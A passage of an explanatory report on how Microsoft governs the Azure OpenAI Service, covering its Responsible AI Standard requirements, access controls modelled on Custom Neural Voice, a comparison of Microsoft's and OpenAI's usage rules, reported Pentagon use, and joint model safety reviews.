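Many businesses that might want the exception also cannot get it, because it has the same account-team requirement as turning off the filters. Lesson's company processed property appraisals containing names and financial details, and had promised its customers that nobody would keep the text after processing. The moderator on Microsoft's external staff answered that there was no self-service way to arrange this and suggested workarounds. Most concerned the company's own logs and security, and would not affect Microsoft's copy. Removing personal details before sending a document, or sending less of it, would help. A volunteer moderator later pointed Lesson to modified abuse monitoring, but warned that it was typically available only to managed customers and that optional features such as saved conversation threads would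 still store data.

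## Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's policies

Microsoft had internal rules for its own AI products when it launched the Azure OpenAI Service, but did not mention them in the launch post. OpenAI had separate rules for GPT-3 and changed them 16 days after the launch. Azure customers had to follow Microsoft's terms, which differed from OpenAI's on some important points.

### Which version applied at the launch

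Microsoft (2022) published version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022, seven months after the launch. It had issued the first version to its staff in autumn 2019. Microsoft (2021) reported that ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams had tried that version, and that some struggled with how open-ended it was and asked for more concrete requirements. By January 2021, Microsoft was showing employees a preview of version 2.

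In September 2021, seven weeks before the launch, Microsoft (2021) described the Standard to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was preparing guidance on AI risk. Microsoft wrote that the Standard set "concrete goals" and that teams carried out an impact assessment for each system, but it did not give a version number. The phrase "concrete goals" sounds more like version 2, since the pilot teams had found version 1 too vague. However, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) dates the update to 2022. Most likely, version 1 was still formally in force in November 2021 and some teams were already working from a draft of version 2.

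Microsoft already used two of the main procedures. It required impact assessments, and by January 2021 it had carried out more than 200 Sensitive Uses reviews, which are extra checks on systems that could seriously affect people. Microsoft did not say, at the launch or when it published version 2, whether the Azure OpenAI Service had gone through either.

### What version 2 requires

Under requirement A1, a team has to complete an Impact Assessment early in a system's development and get its reviewers' approval before development starts. In Microsoft's template, the team lists the stakeholders in each intended use and the possible benefits and harms to them. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage. The Azure OpenAI Service reached a new release stage in January 2023, when it became generally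 available.

It is difficult to list the intended uses of a model that can attempt almost any task involving text. Microsoft had described a similar problem to NIST, using the example of a restaurant that could use its text analytics service to find positive customer reviews or to scan job applicants' CVs for keywords. Scanning CVs could do more harm, and the service's designer often would not know about it. Microsoft argued that the customer was therefore best placed to identify and reduce the risks of its own use, with the developer's cooperation. This argument could support asking customers about their plans, as Microsoft did in 2021, or leaving the matter largely to them, as it has done since 2024.

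Requirement A2 covers Sensitive Uses, which are those that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The team must report such a use to the Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's internal AI policies, and follow any additional requirements from the review. The team must also check for Restricted Uses, on which the Office has already placed specific limits, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission.

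Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, part of a training course, describes how a case proceeds. An employee submits it through a central tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", who advises colleagues on these questions, gathers the facts with the Office and the team involved and looks for guidance in similar cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of Aether, Microsoft's internal committee of AI experts.

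The published text of version 2 does not require an access gate or a content filter for any product. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before releasing it, but a general rule on access would not be any of these. A review under A2 can still make either safeguard compulsory for a particular product, because the team must do what the review requires.

Under Requirement T2, which covers public documentation, a platform service such as Azure OpenAI needs a Transparency Note that explains its capabilities, intended uses and limitations. The note must also give evidence of the system's accuracy and describe how far the results apply to uses Microsoft did not test. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described its Azure OpenAI note as covering the models' techniques, expected uses, limitations and potential biases. The note also builds on OpenAI's system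 cards for models such as GPT-4.

Requirement RS3 covers monitoring after release. The team must document which events it monitors, how quickly it will respond, and how customers and the public can report problems. This monitoring serves mainly to find faults in the system, whereas Microsoft uses abuse monitoring to find customers who break its rules.

When the team identifies a new use, RS3 also requires it to decide whether the system can support that use as it stands, needs more work, or cannot support it. If the system cannot support the use, the Transparency Note must list it as unsupported. The registration forms that Microsoft dropped for most customers in 2024 would have been a convenient source of information about new uses. Since then, Microsoft has presumably had to rely more on feedback and its own contact with customers.

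### The precedent of Custom Neural Voice

Microsoft's clearest explanation of how a review led to access controls concerns Custom Neural Voice, a service whose synthetic voices sound almost identical to a real speaker's. After an approved voice actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines, AT&T used the service to create a Bugs Bunny who chats with visitors to its Dallas store. The obvious danger was that someone would use the service to impersonate a person without their consent.

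Microsoft wrote that it restricted access to the service as a result of its responsible AI program, which included a Sensitive Uses review. It also defined acceptable uses in a Transparency Note and a code of conduct, and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part.

Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, published when the service became generally available in February 2021, explains these controls in more detail. Customers had to apply, and Microsoft reviewed each potential use. The voice actor recorded a statement acknowledging that the customer was making a synthetic voice. Speaker verification software then compared this statement with the training recordings, and the customer could start training only if the voices matched. The contract also required the customer to get the actor's consent and make clear to listeners that the voice was synthetic.

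Azure OpenAI later had many of the same controls as Custom Neural Voice, including customer approval, defined uses and a code of conduct. Sarah Bird and Eric Boyd, who spoke for Microsoft about safeguards at the GPT-3 launch, had done the same for Custom Neural Voice nine months earlier. Microsoft eventually put both products under its Limited Access policy, which it called "an update to our service gating processes".

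Microsoft has confirmed only that it extended the approach to facial recognition, and did not mention Azure OpenAI in that account. We can reasonably infer that it reused the approach for Azure OpenAI, and perhaps that a Sensitive Uses review required it to, but it could also have got the idea from OpenAI's own reviews of GPT-3 applications.

The technical part of the approach does not transfer well to text. Software can check whether two recordings come from the same speaker, which is good evidence that the speaker took part, but no comparable test can show whether a customer wants a persuasive essay for a school debate or for a disinformation campaign.

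### OpenAI drops its waitlist

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI let developers in supported countries sign up for its API and start experimenting immediately. It said progress on its safeguards had made this possible. Over the previous year, it had introduced models that followed instructions better, tools for more truthful question-answering, and a free content filter. OpenAI could also review applications before they went live and monitor them for misuse.

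Developers could now build a prototype before OpenAI reviewed it, while Microsoft chose its customers before they had used the model on Azure. A reviewer can learn more from a working prototype than from a plan, but until the review, anyone who signs up can use the model to produce harmful text. OpenAI had been running its API for 17 months by then and wanted more developers to find useful applications. Microsoft wanted to try out its safeguards on a few customers first.

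OpenAI also published a list of prohibited content in nine categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. It said it banned some types, such as adult content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. It intended to allow some of these uses as the system improved.

### How Microsoft's rules differed

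The November 2024 version of Microsoft's Code of Conduct is detailed enough to compare with OpenAI's 2021 list, although the two are three years apart and the Azure service had since begun to handle images as well as text.

| Example | OpenAI's list, 2021 | Microsoft's code, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest leaflet for an election candidate | Prohibited | No specific rule |
| Deliberately false story about how to vote | Prohibited | Prohibited |
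| Graphic murder scene that does not glorify violence | No specific rule | Prohibited |
| Pornographic story | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Chatbot for companionship | No specific rule | Prohibited |
| Hiring decisions without human oversight | No specific rule | Prohibited |

Both companies had other policies, so a use that these rules don't mention was not necessarily allowed. OpenAI's list covers only content, while Microsoft's code also restricts what customers do with the model. For example, customers may not use it for social scoring or to exploit people's age or disability.

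Microsoft's rule on violence conflicts with its adjustable filter. The games studio could set its filter to let the bandit chief's speech through, but the code prohibits content that "describes, features, or promotes" graphic violence. Microsoft kept this wording in April 2025 and made exceptions for testing and improving safety systems, but none for fiction. OpenAI's 2021 rule restricted fiction less, because it covered only content that promoted or glorified violence or celebrated suffering.

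The 2024 code also banned the use of Azure OpenAI for facial recognition "by or for a police department in the United States". The rule was relevant because the service now included GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which can analyse photographs. Another clause banned police worldwide from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings, including body cameras and dashboard cameras.

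That clause closely matches an earlier Sensitive Uses case, in which Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body and dashboard cameras. Microsoft dates this "redline" to 2018. It did not cite the case in its code, but the wording is so similar that the decision very probably shaped the rule.

The 2024 code was less clear about other users. One clause let customers identify people by their faces for certain registered uses in media, entertainment and accessibility, while the next banned identification from images of faces with no exceptions. In the April 2025 code, Microsoft allowed identification by customers approved for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring. It kept the ban for US police but changed the wording to "a state or local police department", which does not appear to cover federal agencies. It also lifted the general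 ban on companionship chatbots but still banned erotic and romantic ones.

### Military use

The difference between the two companies' rules became a public issue in March 2026. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* cites a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with the Azure OpenAI Service in 2023. OpenAI's usage policies that year prohibited "military and warfare" uses, a blanket ban the company removed in January 2024.

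A Microsoft spokesperson told Wired that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's terms. The spokesperson did not say exactly when the Pentagon got access, but said that the service was not approved for "top secret" work until 2025. The claim that the Pentagon tested the service in 2023 rests on unnamed sources. Gizmodo did not report what the Pentagon supposedly used the models for, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft immediately responded to its questions.

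The evidence does not show that anyone deliberately avoided OpenAI's ban, so "workaround" is too strong a word. If the Pentagon used the service as Microsoft's customer, it had to follow Microsoft's terms. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version of Microsoft's code specifically bans military use, although both have general rules against harming people. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could have required Microsoft to pass on the ban, but Microsoft's reply gives no sign of this. Anyone who read only OpenAI's policy in 2023 would probably have assumed that armed forces could not use its models at all.

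### Reviewing new models together

Microsoft and OpenAI set separate rules for customers but review some models together. Microsoft told the UK government in October 2023 that the two companies had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. A model that reaches a capability threshold the companies have agreed on must be reviewed before its first release or before either company deploys it further. Staff document the model's risks and how they have measured and reduced them. The evidence can include outside evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

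The board had reviewed several models by then, including GPT-4. When it described the board, Microsoft did not specify the thresholds or say whether a review had ever delayed or blocked a release. It also did not say whether the board reviewed GPT-3, which was already on sale through OpenAI's API when the two companies set up the process.

Microsoft began testing at least one model well before customers could use it. Chambers, in Technology Record, quoted Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, on a new model the company received from OpenAI in summer 2022. Microsoft immediately assembled testers to probe the raw model's capabilities and limitations, and used their findings to plan safeguards. The model was probably GPT-4, which reached Azure in March 2023.

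After the joint review, Microsoft separately checks the model as part of a product, with safeguards such as filters in place. For Bing Chat, its own chatbot, Microsoft could test the complete product. For Azure OpenAI, it can test the model with the filter, but the customer builds the rest, so they have to test the finished application.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that the company's pre-deployment oversight and review included "every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service". This is the clearest confirmation that Microsoft reviewed OpenAI's models for Azure specifically, though "flagship" may exclude smaller versions, such as the "mini" and "nano" models that Microsoft also sells.

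Microsoft has since reorganised the Standard into separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, with additional requirements in particular cases, such as for the most capable models or for agents. In its 2026 report, Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. To handle this volume, it asks employees a few factual questions about a product and automatically directs them to the relevant requirements. The example model reviews in the report are of Microsoft's own models, such as MAI-Thinking-1.

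Microsoft also carried out more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews over those 12 months, a monthly rate about three times that of July 2019 to January 2021. Nearly 30% involved products it was building for particular customers. If a hospital hires Microsoft to build a system for prioritising patients, that system should therefore get a Sensitive Uses review, but if the hospital itself builds the system on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft may never learn that it exists.
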